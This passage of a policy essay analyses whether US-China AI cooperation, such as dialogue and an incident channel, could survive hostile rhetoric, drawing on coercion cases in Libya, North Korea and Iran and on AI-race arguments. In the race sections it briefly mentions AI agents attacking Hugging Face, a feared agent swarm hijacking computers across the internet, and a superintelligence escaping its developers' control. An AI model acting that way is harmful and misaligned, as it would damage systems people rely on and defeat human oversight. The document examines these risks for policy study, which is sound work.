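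The two rivalries also differ in ideology. Moscow funded revolutionary movements around the world and hoped for the end of capitalism, so American leaders who hoped for the end of communism were responding in kind. Patricia Kim of Brookings argues that Beijing, by contrast, does not try to overthrow democracies or impose its model on others, apart from its claim to Taiwan. If she is right, the US and China would have less mutual threat to set aside. But Chinese leaders might also find a declared American aim of regime change more shocking than Soviet leaders found Reagan's speeches, because China would not have declared a similar aim itself.

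Matthew Turpin, a former US official who took part in the same debate, disagrees with Kim and believes that a cold war already exists. Like Pottinger and Gallagher, he also believes that the Chinese Communist Party felt threatened even when American policy was friendly. He cites a January 2013 speech in which Xi Jinping told officials to study how the Soviet party had destroyed itself by allowing attacks on its own history.

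When Soviet leaders negotiated with Reagan, no ruling communist party in a superpower had ever fallen. Gorbachev then opened his country to inspectors, foreign visitors and new ideas, and by the end of 1991 his party had lost power and the Soviet Union had dissolved. His domestic reforms arguably did far more to cause this than his agreements with Washington, but Chinese leaders have reason to be wary of both. They can also read NSDD-75, the now-public directive in which Reagan approved scientific exchanges partly as a way to change the Soviet system. The directive supports their fear of subversion through academic exchanges, but that fear applies less to a warning line, which doesn't bring anyone into the country.

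## Negotiating with governments that fear overthrow

Soviet leaders had thousands of nuclear weapons when they negotiated with Reagan, and nobody expected them to disarm unilaterally. Libya, North Korea and Iran had much less protection when the United States pressed them to abandon their nuclear programmes. All three reached agreements with Washington. Libya's ruler was overthrown and killed eight years after his agreement, North Korea went on to build a bomb, and Iran's leaders came under American and Israeli attack.

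### The assurance dilemma

Estimates of how often American threats succeed run from 18 to 31 per cent, according to Reid Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025). The usual explanations for failure are that the target thinks Washington is bluffing or that it can bear the pain. Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, adds that a target may refuse because it expects to suffer whether or not it complies. A threat therefore needs to come with an assurance that the target will not be harmed if it complies.

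Threats and assurances are hard to combine. A government that masses troops, recruits allies and passes sanctions laws makes its threat more believable, but it also gives the target more reason to doubt that the punishment would stop if it complied. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma.

A simple inequality, with invented numbers, captures the logic. Let H be the threatened harm, a the chance of suffering it after refusing, b the chance of suffering it after complying, and C the cost of the concession itself. Complying makes sense if

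C < (a−b)H.

Suppose a government would lose 3 by meeting a demand and 10 if the threatened harm occurred. If the chance of harm is 80 per cent when it refuses and 10 per cent when it complies, complying avoids an expected loss of 7, so it gives way. If the government making the threat then masses troops, those chances might rise to 90 and 70 per cent. The threat is more credible, but complying now avoids an expected loss of only 2, so the target refuses. A harsher punishment can still work if some gap remains between the two chances, since complying would avoid an expected loss of 4 if the harm were 20. But if rulers believe that Washington will overthrow them either way, harm is equally likely whether they comply or refuse, and no threat is large enough to make them comply. Giving up weapons may even make harm more likely than refusing would, because a disarmed government is easier to attack.

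Rulers can fear being punished even if they comply, and even when the government threatening them is sincere. That government may attach one punishment to several demands, so that giving up weapons brings no relief while a dispute over human rights continues. Its allies or parliament may punish them anyway. A confession may also reveal so much that the government decides to punish them after all. Pauly found that targets were more willing to concede when negotiators tied each sanction to a single demand, excluded anyone who might wreck the talks, and showed the target how much they already knew.

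An open demand for regime change creates a different problem, because a ruler who must step down has nothing to gain by agreeing. Both problems arose with Iraq. Saddam Hussein had destroyed his banned weapons in the 1990s, but he came to believe that sanctions would never end, and told advisers that Iraq would be under sanctions whether or not it accepted inspectors. He stopped cooperating with inspectors in August 1998. That October, a new US law made it American policy to support his removal. A later CIA report said the law had increased Iraqi suspicions.

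Yet Saddam let inspectors return in November 2002, when President George W. Bush was threatening to invade. Pauly concedes that his theory does not explain this. A government that is frightened enough may accept even intrusive inspections demanded by an enemy committed to removing it. The United States still invaded four months after the inspectors returned, which gave other rulers less reason to accept inspections.

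### Libya's bargain

In 1986 American aircraft bombed a home of the Libyan leader, Muammar Qaddafi. Qaddafi concluded that Washington wanted to remove him, which Pauly thinks was correct, and kept working towards a nuclear weapon. In 1998 Washington and London separated their demands about the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, in Scotland, from those about weapons. The United Nations would lift its sanctions if Libya handed over two suspects in the bombing, but American sanctions over weapons would stay. Libya handed over the men the following year.

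Secret talks on the weapons began in March 2003, and Qaddafi suspected a trap. In October, American and British agents seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya and took the evidence to his government privately. Qaddafi's son later said this discretion had convinced his father of their good faith. When American soldiers captured Saddam in December, Qaddafi hesitated again until Britain's prime minister, Tony Blair, called to reassure him. Libya announced on 19 December that it would give up its weapons programmes.

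Washington restored full diplomatic relations with Libya in 2006, and Britain and Libya promised in a letter not to use force against each other. In 2011 Libyans rose against Qaddafi. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, President Barack Obama said that Qaddafi must leave, and NATO's air campaign helped rebels defeat him. The rebels killed him that October. Pauly compared the memoirs of Obama and several of his advisers and found that the 2003 bargain had barely figured in their deliberations.

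Vice President Dick Cheney credited the invasion of Iraq with frightening Qaddafi into disarming. But the talks began shortly before the invasion, and Saddam's capture nearly ended them, so fear alone does not explain the timing. Sanctions had badly damaged Libya's oil industry, and some historians think Qaddafi traded away a programme that barely worked. Most accounts of the talks come from the American and British side, which makes Libyan motives hard to judge.

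The two governments turned on Qaddafi because of an uprising, and probably weren't planning to attack him when they disarmed him in 2003. But other rulers have little reason to care whether the attack was planned, since the promise failed as soon as circumstances changed.

### North Korea and the "axis of evil"

In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor and plants that could supply plutonium for bombs. The United States promised fuel oil, two reactors less suited to making weapons, steps towards normal relations, and a formal assurance that it would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against North Korea. In October 2000 each government declared that it had no hostile intent towards the other.

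Bush took a harder line. In January 2002 he grouped North Korea with Iran and Iraq in an "axis of evil", though he said in Seoul three weeks later that he did not intend to invade. That October an American envoy, James Kelly, accused North Korea of secretly working to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. American officials said the North Koreans admitted it, which North Korea later denied. North Korea proposed a non-aggression treaty, and the United States declined. The United States and its partners then stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled inspectors in December. In January 2003 it announced it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear device.

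Critics of the 1994 agreement say that North Korea was cheating all along. The enrichment work probably began in the late 1990s, so Bush's speech cannot have caused it. Defenders reply that the United States was years late with the reactors and that some officials wanted the agreement to fail. John Bolton, then at the State Department, wrote in his memoirs that the enrichment intelligence was the hammer he had been looking for to shatter it. Both accounts are plausible. The speech probably did the most harm after Kelly's accusation, when each government needed to believe that the other still wanted a deal. The freeze, which had lasted eight years, then collapsed in about three months.

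Hostile words did not end negotiations for good. In September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons, and the United States said it had no intention of attacking. The agreement soon faltered over American financial measures against a Macau bank that held North Korean money, which shows how a punishment over one issue can undermine an agreement on another.

In 2018 Bolton, by then Trump's national security adviser, held up Libya as a model for North Korea. North Korean state media replied that Washington had coaxed Libya into disarming and then "swallowed it up by force", as Pauly recounts. Kim Jong Un still met Trump in Singapore a few weeks later, but he kept his weapons.

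### Iran's deal and the war of 2026

In its 2015 agreement with the United States, China and four other powers, Iran accepted close inspection and limits on uranium enrichment in return for relief from nuclear sanctions. This was four years after Qaddafi's death, so the Libyan example had not made such bargains impossible. Pauly gives much of the credit to assurance. Obama's negotiators kept sanctions over missiles and human rights separate, and a new law limited the power of Congress to block the relief. Others emphasise American willingness to let Iran keep enriching some uranium, or the election of a moderate president, Hassan Rouhani, in 2013, although secret talks had begun the year before.

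Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although his own administration had certified that Iran was complying. He restored the sanctions and added demands about missiles and Iran's role in the region. Months before the withdrawal, John Bolton had written that America's "declared policy" should be to end Iran's Islamic Revolution. Trump then hired Bolton, but did not adopt that as his official aim.

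The new sanctions hurt more than the old ones. Iran's oil exports had fallen to just over a million barrels a day when it made concessions between 2013 and 2015, and they fell below half a million in 2020. This time Iran enriched more uranium and enriched it to higher levels. When President Joe Biden tried to revive the agreement in 2021, Iran wanted a written guarantee that no later president would abandon it. A senior American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make".

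Iran's behaviour in 2003 counts against Pauly's theory. After the invasion of Iraq, Iran scaled back its secret weapons work although Washington had offered no assurance. Pauly attributes the cutback to extreme fear, and notes that Iran hid part of the programme instead of ending it.

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a much larger war on 28 February 2026. Five days before the war began, *Why Iran talks should deal only with nuclear issues* (Kelanic 2026) called regime change neither achievable nor necessary. The attackers killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day of the war. *After the strike* (O'Hanlon and Talmadge 2026) said Trump hoped to overthrow the government as well as damage the nuclear programme. His stated purpose kept changing (Lin-Greenberg 2026, *The ambiguity spiral in Iran*). By November Trump was saying he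 had not cared much about regime change, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

In an interview during the war's first week, published as Brown University's *A nuclear security scholar's take on recent military actions in Iran* (2026), Pauly predicted that Iran's government would probably survive, become more repressive and want nuclear weapons more. It did survive, and War on the Rocks' *Tehran is a Different Beast Now* describes power shifting to military hardliners around Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) argues that foreign attacks often let such governments present themselves as defenders of national sovereignty.

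Even so, Iran's leaders kept negotiating. They accepted a ceasefire on 8 April and signed a memorandum in June that allowed 60 days to settle the nuclear and sanctions questions. The deadline passed on 17 August without a deal, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). According to Tiền Phong's *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới*, President Masoud Pezeshkian said on 4 December that Iran had been attacked three times during earlier negotiations but was still ready to talk. Iran's leaders will talk to governments that tried to topple them, but they will not disarm in exchange for a promise. They want a guarantee against new attacks, and they still refuse to send Iran's enriched uranium abroad.

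The deadlock has causes besides mistrust. The June memorandum unravelled over control of the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). CEBRI's *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran* argues more broadly that American aims and credibility did not match Iran's ability to fight back by unconventional means. In *A misguided war, a flawed deal, and a dangerous future* (2026), William Wechsler of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, defends much of Trump's earlier pressure but faults both the 2018 withdrawal and the 2026 war.

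### What Beijing has taken from these cases

China abstained when the Security Council authorised force in Libya in 2011, and its diplomats soon objected that NATO was exceeding its mandate. That October, China joined Russia in vetoing a resolution on Syria. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, wrote in 2017 that deep mistrust between Washington and Pyongyang had made their agreements very hard to carry out. China had also signed the 2015 agreement with Iran, which an American president later abandoned.

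Chinese comment on the 2026 war has been blunter. According to HotNews' *Cât mai durează războiul pornit de SUA în Iran*, the Chinese military's account on X listed five lessons from the attack, including that the most damaging miscalculation is blind faith in peace. *The illusion of peace* (2026), in the state weekly Beijing Review, called the June memorandum a bad deal for Iran. Others saw American weakness. Zhou (2026), in *8 takeaways from the US-Iran war*, pointed to the power of unconventional warfare and to America's crumbling alliances and weakening control of the seas. A reader could conclude from this that China should arm itself well and distrust American promises, but not that it should stop talking to Washington.

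Beijing agreed to hold the AI dialogue in May 2026, about six weeks after the ceasefire, even though the United States had tried to overthrow a friendly government in Iran. The war also threatened China's oil supply, since China buys more than 80 per cent of Iran's oil exports, according to a researcher quoted by HotNews. But Washington had said in writing that it did not seek regime change in China. Beijing seems to distinguish between what the United States does to other governments and what it intends for the Party, and that distinction would disappear if Washington declared that it wanted to remove the Party from power.

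### Why China's position is different

China has hundreds of nuclear weapons, so an American president could not attack its leaders as Trump attacked Iran's without risking American cities. This makes overthrow by force much less likely than it was for Qaddafi or Khamenei. Nuclear weapons do not protect the Communist Party from subversion or economic pressure, the dangers Chinese leaders talk about most.

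AI cooperation also need not involve disarmament. Libya and Iran had to hand over or restrict something that might have protected them, whereas China would keep its models, chips and weapons if it agreed to an incident channel. Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes telling a rival "I mean you no harm" from threatening to harm it unless it complies. The assurance dilemma arises only with such a threat, and an incident channel requires none because both governments have their own reasons to want one.

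The same dilemma would arise if Washington used pressure to obtain limits on Chinese AI, as Chris McGuire proposes to do with tighter export controls. Beijing would want to know whether the controls would ease once it complied, and it would find any such promise hard to believe if Washington had declared that it aimed to end Party rule. Beijing would also fear inspections, as Qaddafi did, because what inspectors learned about Chinese laboratories could help Washington choose its next sanctions.

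Pauly gives similar advice about Taiwan. He wants the United States to strengthen the island's defences while assuring Beijing that it accepts the status quo, and he warns that demands over trade, espionage and human rights could get tangled up with that assurance. American negotiators seeking limits on AI would have to keep those limits separate from all of those disputes and say which controls the United States would lift in return.

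## Racing China for a decisive lead in AI

A US president could make Chinese leaders fear regime change just by declaring that the United States meant to win the AI race. Many who think the race matters expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of this as enough superiority "to achieve complete world domination". An American government with that much power might leave the Chinese Communist Party in office, but the Party would then rule only as long as Washington allowed it.

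### How a lead could become power over rivals

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) traces the reasoning behind the race. AI systems take over the work of improving AI, so the leader's advantage keeps growing. The leader then uses its systems to develop new weapons, such as drone swarms, missile defences and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation. Eventually it can disarm its rivals with little harm to itself, or threaten to, and permanently shut down their AI programmes.

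The first part of this may have begun. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

A decisive military lead is more doubtful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that AI could find hidden submarines and missile launchers or build a missile defence that nothing could get through. It also cites James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart such efforts even if they were directed by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Other analysts expect spies to erode any lead quickly. But Rendall and his co-authors warn that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. Chinese leaders therefore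 have reason to worry about a decisive American lead even if they think it unlikely.

The winner might not need to use force. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays reportedly influenced Washington, suggested offering China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of noninterference in its affairs. That guarantee resembles the assurance Beijing has requested since 2021. But China would receive it only when it could no longer resist the United States, which would be strong enough to break the promise at will.

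### From a coalition of democracies to "whoever wins AI, wins"

Amodei set out an influential version of this aim in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to secure its supply chains, develop AI quickly, and delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and would share the benefits with countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Its worst adversaries would become increasingly isolated and eventually find it better to "give up competing with democracies". *The Hopium Wars*, a critique by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, reproduces the passage.

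Amodei hoped that this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies kept the upper hand. Many Americans associate 1991 with victory in the Cold War, but for the Chinese Communist Party it is the year its Soviet counterpart fell.

Amodei went further in other passages, writing that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, partly to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. He also thought that uncensored AI could give individuals "powerful tools for undermining repressive governments". The British commentator Richard D. North (2025) doubted this would work, replying in *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace"* that authoritarian governments seem quite good at controlling airwaves and handsets. But China's minister of state security has warned of such a use of AI, so Beijing evidently takes the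 danger seriously.

Amodei's 2024 proposal combined lasting superiority with pressure and information that could weaken Party rule. He was expressing his hopes as a private citizen and did not explicitly call for regime change, but a Chinese official could easily conclude that the proposal was meant to end Party rule.

The US government adopted the language of winning but not the talk of undermining governments. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The programme would aim to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title and called it imperative that the United States and its allies win. Chinese leaders reportedly give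 this plan more weight than Trump's compliments.

On 13 September 2026, Trump said "We're leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Neither he nor the Action Plan said what the United States would do to China after winning. Trump may have meant little more than commercial success and prestige, but Chinese planners can read what Aschenbrenner and Amodei thought a winner could do.

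### The Manhattan trap

Critics of racing often accept that superintelligence would be decisive and argue that this is the reason not to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts by assuming, as supporters of a race usually do, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know what is at stake.

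If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence, above all because superintelligence might stop its nuclear weapons from deterring an attack. Katzke and Futerman find only three cases in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand the importance of superintelligence, but this contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The United States might keep the project secret, but this is probably impossible at the scale required. Or China might believe it could win, but then the race would be close and an American victory uncertain. Otherwise, China might attack data centres and chip factories with cyber or conventional weapons, hoping that the conflict would stay limited.

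An American project that avoided war would still face two dangers at home. A system able to overpower the Chinese armed forces could presumably overpower the American ones too if it escaped control, and a rushed project would have less time to prevent that. If the system stayed under control, whoever commanded it would be powerful enough to override democratic checks. Katzke and Futerman write that Amodei's "eternal 1991" gives China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security.

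They conclude that the race is a problem of trust, like the stag hunt, and not a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give numbers for the view that the critics reject:

| What the two countries do | Payoff to the US on the pro-racing view | Payoff to the US if winning is itself dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The US races and China holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
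| The US holds back and China races | 0 | 0 |

The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma. The last column swaps the top two payoffs to represent Katzke and Futerman's argument. Each country would prefer to hold back there if it was confident enough that the other would too. Chinese leaders would need much more confidence if they thought that losing the race would also end Party rule, so Washington could make a deal harder to reach just by describing what it hoped to do after winning.

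Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar argument about preventive war. They consider such a war particularly plausible if a country will not or cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. If the US declared that it sought regime change in China, it would come close to announcing that it would use AGI to dominate China.

Katzke and Futerman hope that inspections could provide the missing confidence. They think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy, as nuclear weapons programmes largely were. This is the weakest part of their case, because in 2026 the most advanced American models come from companies that sell them for ordinary work, and the same data centres could serve customers one month and train a stronger system the next. AI is also hard to count, and Rendall and colleagues warn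 that each country might therefore overestimate its own chances.

Tegmark goes further than the trust argument. He calls the contest a "suicide race" because nobody yet knows how to control AGI and both countries would lose if either built it. If he is right, the United States should hold back even if China does not. He wants each government to set safety standards for its own companies out of self-interest, and to pause AGI until someone can show that it is safe.

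### Is China racing?

All these arguments for an American race depend on China racing too, or being about to. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, expressed his doubts in the title of a paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction: The Rhetoric and Reality of the AI Race*. Rendall and colleagues argue that the story of a race took hold in the United States, while China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Technology companies have an interest in this story because they can use it to argue against regulation. OpenAI, for example, has warned that rules on copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China.

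Still, the race is at least partly real. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, and Chinese models are by some measures as capable as American ones, according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who distrusts Anthropic, wrote that he expected AI to program as well as he does within a year. He kept working because other companies would build the same systems anyway, which left him "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", Zhang reports.

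Liu was describing competition between companies. There is much less evidence that Beijing plans to dominate the world with AI. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it plausible that a leader could at some point turn its advantage into a lasting one, so the dispute is mainly about what China intends. US policy could change those intentions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race. If a US president announced an aim of total victory, Beijing might begin to race for dominance even if it had not been doing so before.

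### The case for keeping China behind

Supporters of an American lead reply that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous. An authoritarian state with a decisive advantage could abolish free elections elsewhere and permanently entrench its own system. Even without that ambition, other countries would depend on its goodwill for their safety. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead because the leaders can shape the rules for the technology. It says the task is largely to avoid squandering an existing lead, especially in computing power.

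Anthropic had made the same case to the Senate in December 2025, when Chhabra (2025) testified that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let the Party close the gap. Both texts describe the rival as the Party, not just China, and Beijing has long objected to that distinction.

Some arguments for racing would apply even without a rival. Earlier AGI would bring cures and growth sooner. Researchers may also need powerful systems to learn how to control them, in which case slowing down would delay safety work too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says this was a good objection in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much, but that current models are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. This weakens the argument for speed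 but leaves open who should be ahead.

Keeping a lead is also different from racing at full speed. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can pursue a general technological advantage without trying to build superintelligence first. Export controls could make it easier for American companies to slow down, because a larger lead would give them more time. But to Beijing, a policy of slowing both countries while keeping China behind looks like permanent second place. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a slowdown on those terms and that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to encourage a mutual deal.

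Bauschard, an American education blogger, thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he has demonstrated it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. These questions are fair, and they apply equally to an American lead. If a small advantage in AI does not bring domination, China has less reason to fear American success, and the United States has less reason to insist on a lead.

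A deeper disagreement is about which catastrophe to fear more. One reader of Tegmark's essay suggested that Amodei considers permanent authoritarian rule more likely than losing control of AI, whereas most people who want to stop the race think the reverse. People who mainly fear authoritarian rule will accept some risk of an accident to stay ahead of China, while those more worried about an accident will accept a stronger China in return for mutual restraint.

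### The September 2026 test

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, eight days before the AI dialogue opened in New York. He was alarmed by the speed of progress and by the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that every leading AI company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

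The essay thus asked for both cooperation with China and continued pressure on it. Amodei wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's help, but that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He also wanted action against the use of data centres abroad to get round the controls.

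A few days earlier, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US government's cybersecurity agency had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models. In this technique, called distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on an advanced model's answers to large numbers of questions. American officials had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba of this. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, said that many AI companies used distillation, and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly.

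Distillation can be common practice and still break a company's rules, so the two governments' claims did not entirely contradict each other. Safety testing, like distillation, requires putting many questions to a model. American officials who believe that Chinese companies use models' answers to copy them will therefore hesitate to give Chinese testers that access.

On 13 September the Party newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook". Outside China, The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* had already used the phrase about an earlier essay of his. Global Times accused Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese AI first and negotiate afterwards, according to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026). It objected to the chip restrictions, the campaign against distillation,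 and tighter security to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that hold what a trained system has learned.

Tighter security would also keep dangerous models away from criminals, so Global Times was treating a safety measure as containment. Critics of Amodei call this kind of reaction a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a complaint that Amodei ignores the problem entirely.

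Global Times complained that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, which is an argument for including China in the talks, not for ending contact with the United States. On 14 September the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" but urged all parties to work together. The first session opened on 20 September, followed by Xi's state visit and the announcement of the incident channel.

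In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci called it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after such descriptions. Beijing negotiated anyway, with a government whose president had just said that whoever won AI would win. Bessent had himself warned that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. The openly stated US aim of staying ahead in AI therefore did not stop the talks.

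September was a much weaker test of whether cooperation would survive a declared aim of regime change. The harshest description of China came from Amodei, a company executive whose call to slow down Trump had rejected, so Chinese officials could condemn him without criticising the president they were about to meet. The American agencies spoke for the government, but they accused companies of copying and did not question the Party's right to rule. Washington also took no new action comparable to the arms sales and visits that had led Beijing to suspend talks in the past.

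Beijing had strong reasons not to cancel the session. The two governments had planned it before the essay appeared, and calling it off would have endangered a summit Xi wanted. Trump then gave Xi a state banquet, a military flyover and a tour of the new White House ballroom, as Mint reported. These events don't show what Xi would have done if Trump had used Amodei's words, or had said he wanted the Party gone.

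The talks that survived also required very little of either country. Amodei used harsher language than Trump but wanted far deeper cooperation, including checks on whether China was complying with a slowdown. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a New York institution that studies relations with Asia, asked what cooperation on the safety of advanced AI would look like while the United States restricted China's access to the chips needed to build it. The governments would have to answer Lee's question to negotiate limits on AI development, though not to hold a first exchange of views.

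Falcucci also warned about public opinion in democracies, citing a study which found that describing an adversary in negative terms makes people more resistant to cooperating with it, even against a shared threat. The study did not cover political leaders. But a president who wanted Congress to fund an exchange of testing methods, or to exempt it from a ban, would need public support, and years of speeches about defeating China could make that support harder to win.

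## Which AI agreements could outlast open hostility

If Washington turned openly hostile to China, some of the more demanding of the five forms of AI cooperation would probably outlast easier ones. Rules that each government sets for its own developers demand more than exchanging testing methods, but they would probably last longer because neither government needs the other to keep them. An agreement's chances of surviving depend on what a country must reveal, what it loses if the other cheats, whether it can detect the cheating, and what it still gains by staying when relations collapse.

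The table shows how each form of cooperation might fare under three American policies. The last column is the least certain because no US government has formally declared regime change in China to be its aim.

| Form of cooperation | Managed competition | Declared aim of victory | Declared aim of regime change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | Likely to last, with breaks | Likely to last, with longer breaks and less substance | Unlikely to last at senior level; low-level contact possible |
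| Warning of incidents | Likely to last once it works | Likely to last if it already works | Possible if it already works; very hard to start |
| Exchanging testing methods | Possible for general methods | Doubtful, even for general methods | Very unlikely |
| Parallel domestic rules | Likely to last where they protect the country that makes them | Likely to last, with pressure to relax rules that slow development | Controls on access and misuse likely to last; rules that slow development likely to go |
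| Verified limits on development | Unlikely for now | Very unlikely | Almost impossible without a shared disaster |

### Talking and warning

Delegates to an AI dialogue reveal little beyond their government's opinions, and an insincere delegation wastes only the other country's time and is fairly easy to spot. Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that officials cannot take the other side's assurances on trust, but can often tell whether it has thought seriously about a danger. Former American officials interviewed by Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* said that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can study the Americans in the same way, and both sides have more reason to do so when they regard each other as enemies.

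Even under managed competition, talks stop and restart, and they can also end through neglect. The 2024 Geneva channel did not survive the change of US administration. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) attributes this mainly to the channel's reliance on general diplomats, who had neither technical knowledge of advanced models nor authority over them. If Washington declared that its aim was victory, the breaks would be longer, but Beijing has already negotiated with a president who said that whoever wins AI wins. If Washington declared that its aim was regime change, a senior Chinese official who attended talks would look weak or disloyal. Lower-level diplomats might still meet, as US and Chinese ambassadors did in the 1950s.

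Warning a rival about an AI accident reveals more than ordinary talks do, because the sender admits that something has gone wrong. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh propose limiting messages to technical facts and leaving out questions of blame. If one country hid an accident, the other would find it hard to detect, but would be no worse off than without the channel unless it had come to rely on being told. An attack disguised as an accident would do more damage than a hidden accident.

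Both countries gain from the channel when an accident looks like an attack. Lawfare gives the example of an American military drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. Washington would want the Chinese military to know that the drone's behaviour was unintended. Chinese commanders would be quicker to suspect an attack if the US president had called for the end of Party rule, so the channel would matter more.

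China might not answer a call on an AI crisis channel. Elmgren and Koh point out that calls on the presidents' hotline went unanswered after the Belgrade bombing in 1999 and the aircraft collision in 2001. The two countries' defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice of a call, which is too slow when an AI agent is breaking into a power grid. China ignored these lines even when Washington had no declared aim of ending Party rule. If Washington adopted that aim, Beijing might formally keep the AI channel but stop answering calls. Officials who had already used the channel to settle a real incident would have the most reason to answer. If the channel did not yet exist, few Chinese officials would risk proposing one.

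### Which safety research helps a rival least

Countries that exchange testing methods reveal what they know about making AI safe, and some of that knowledge also helps make AI stronger. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) rates four kinds of joint work by their risks.

| Joint work | Advances dangerous AI everywhere | Helps the rival gain ground | Exposes other secrets | Gives the rival a chance to do harm |
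|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Research on verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Testing of models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are safest because they mostly consist of what both countries already know. One example is a common definition of an AI incident, which an incident channel would also need. Verification research is meant to produce ways to check claims, such as a developer's account of how much computing power it used to train a model. The partners can restrict a check to facts they have agreed to disclose, much as the Open Skies Treaty limited the resolution of sensors on observation flights. But a partner could hide a flaw in the verification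 system that would later let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the system's code and paying people to find such flaws.

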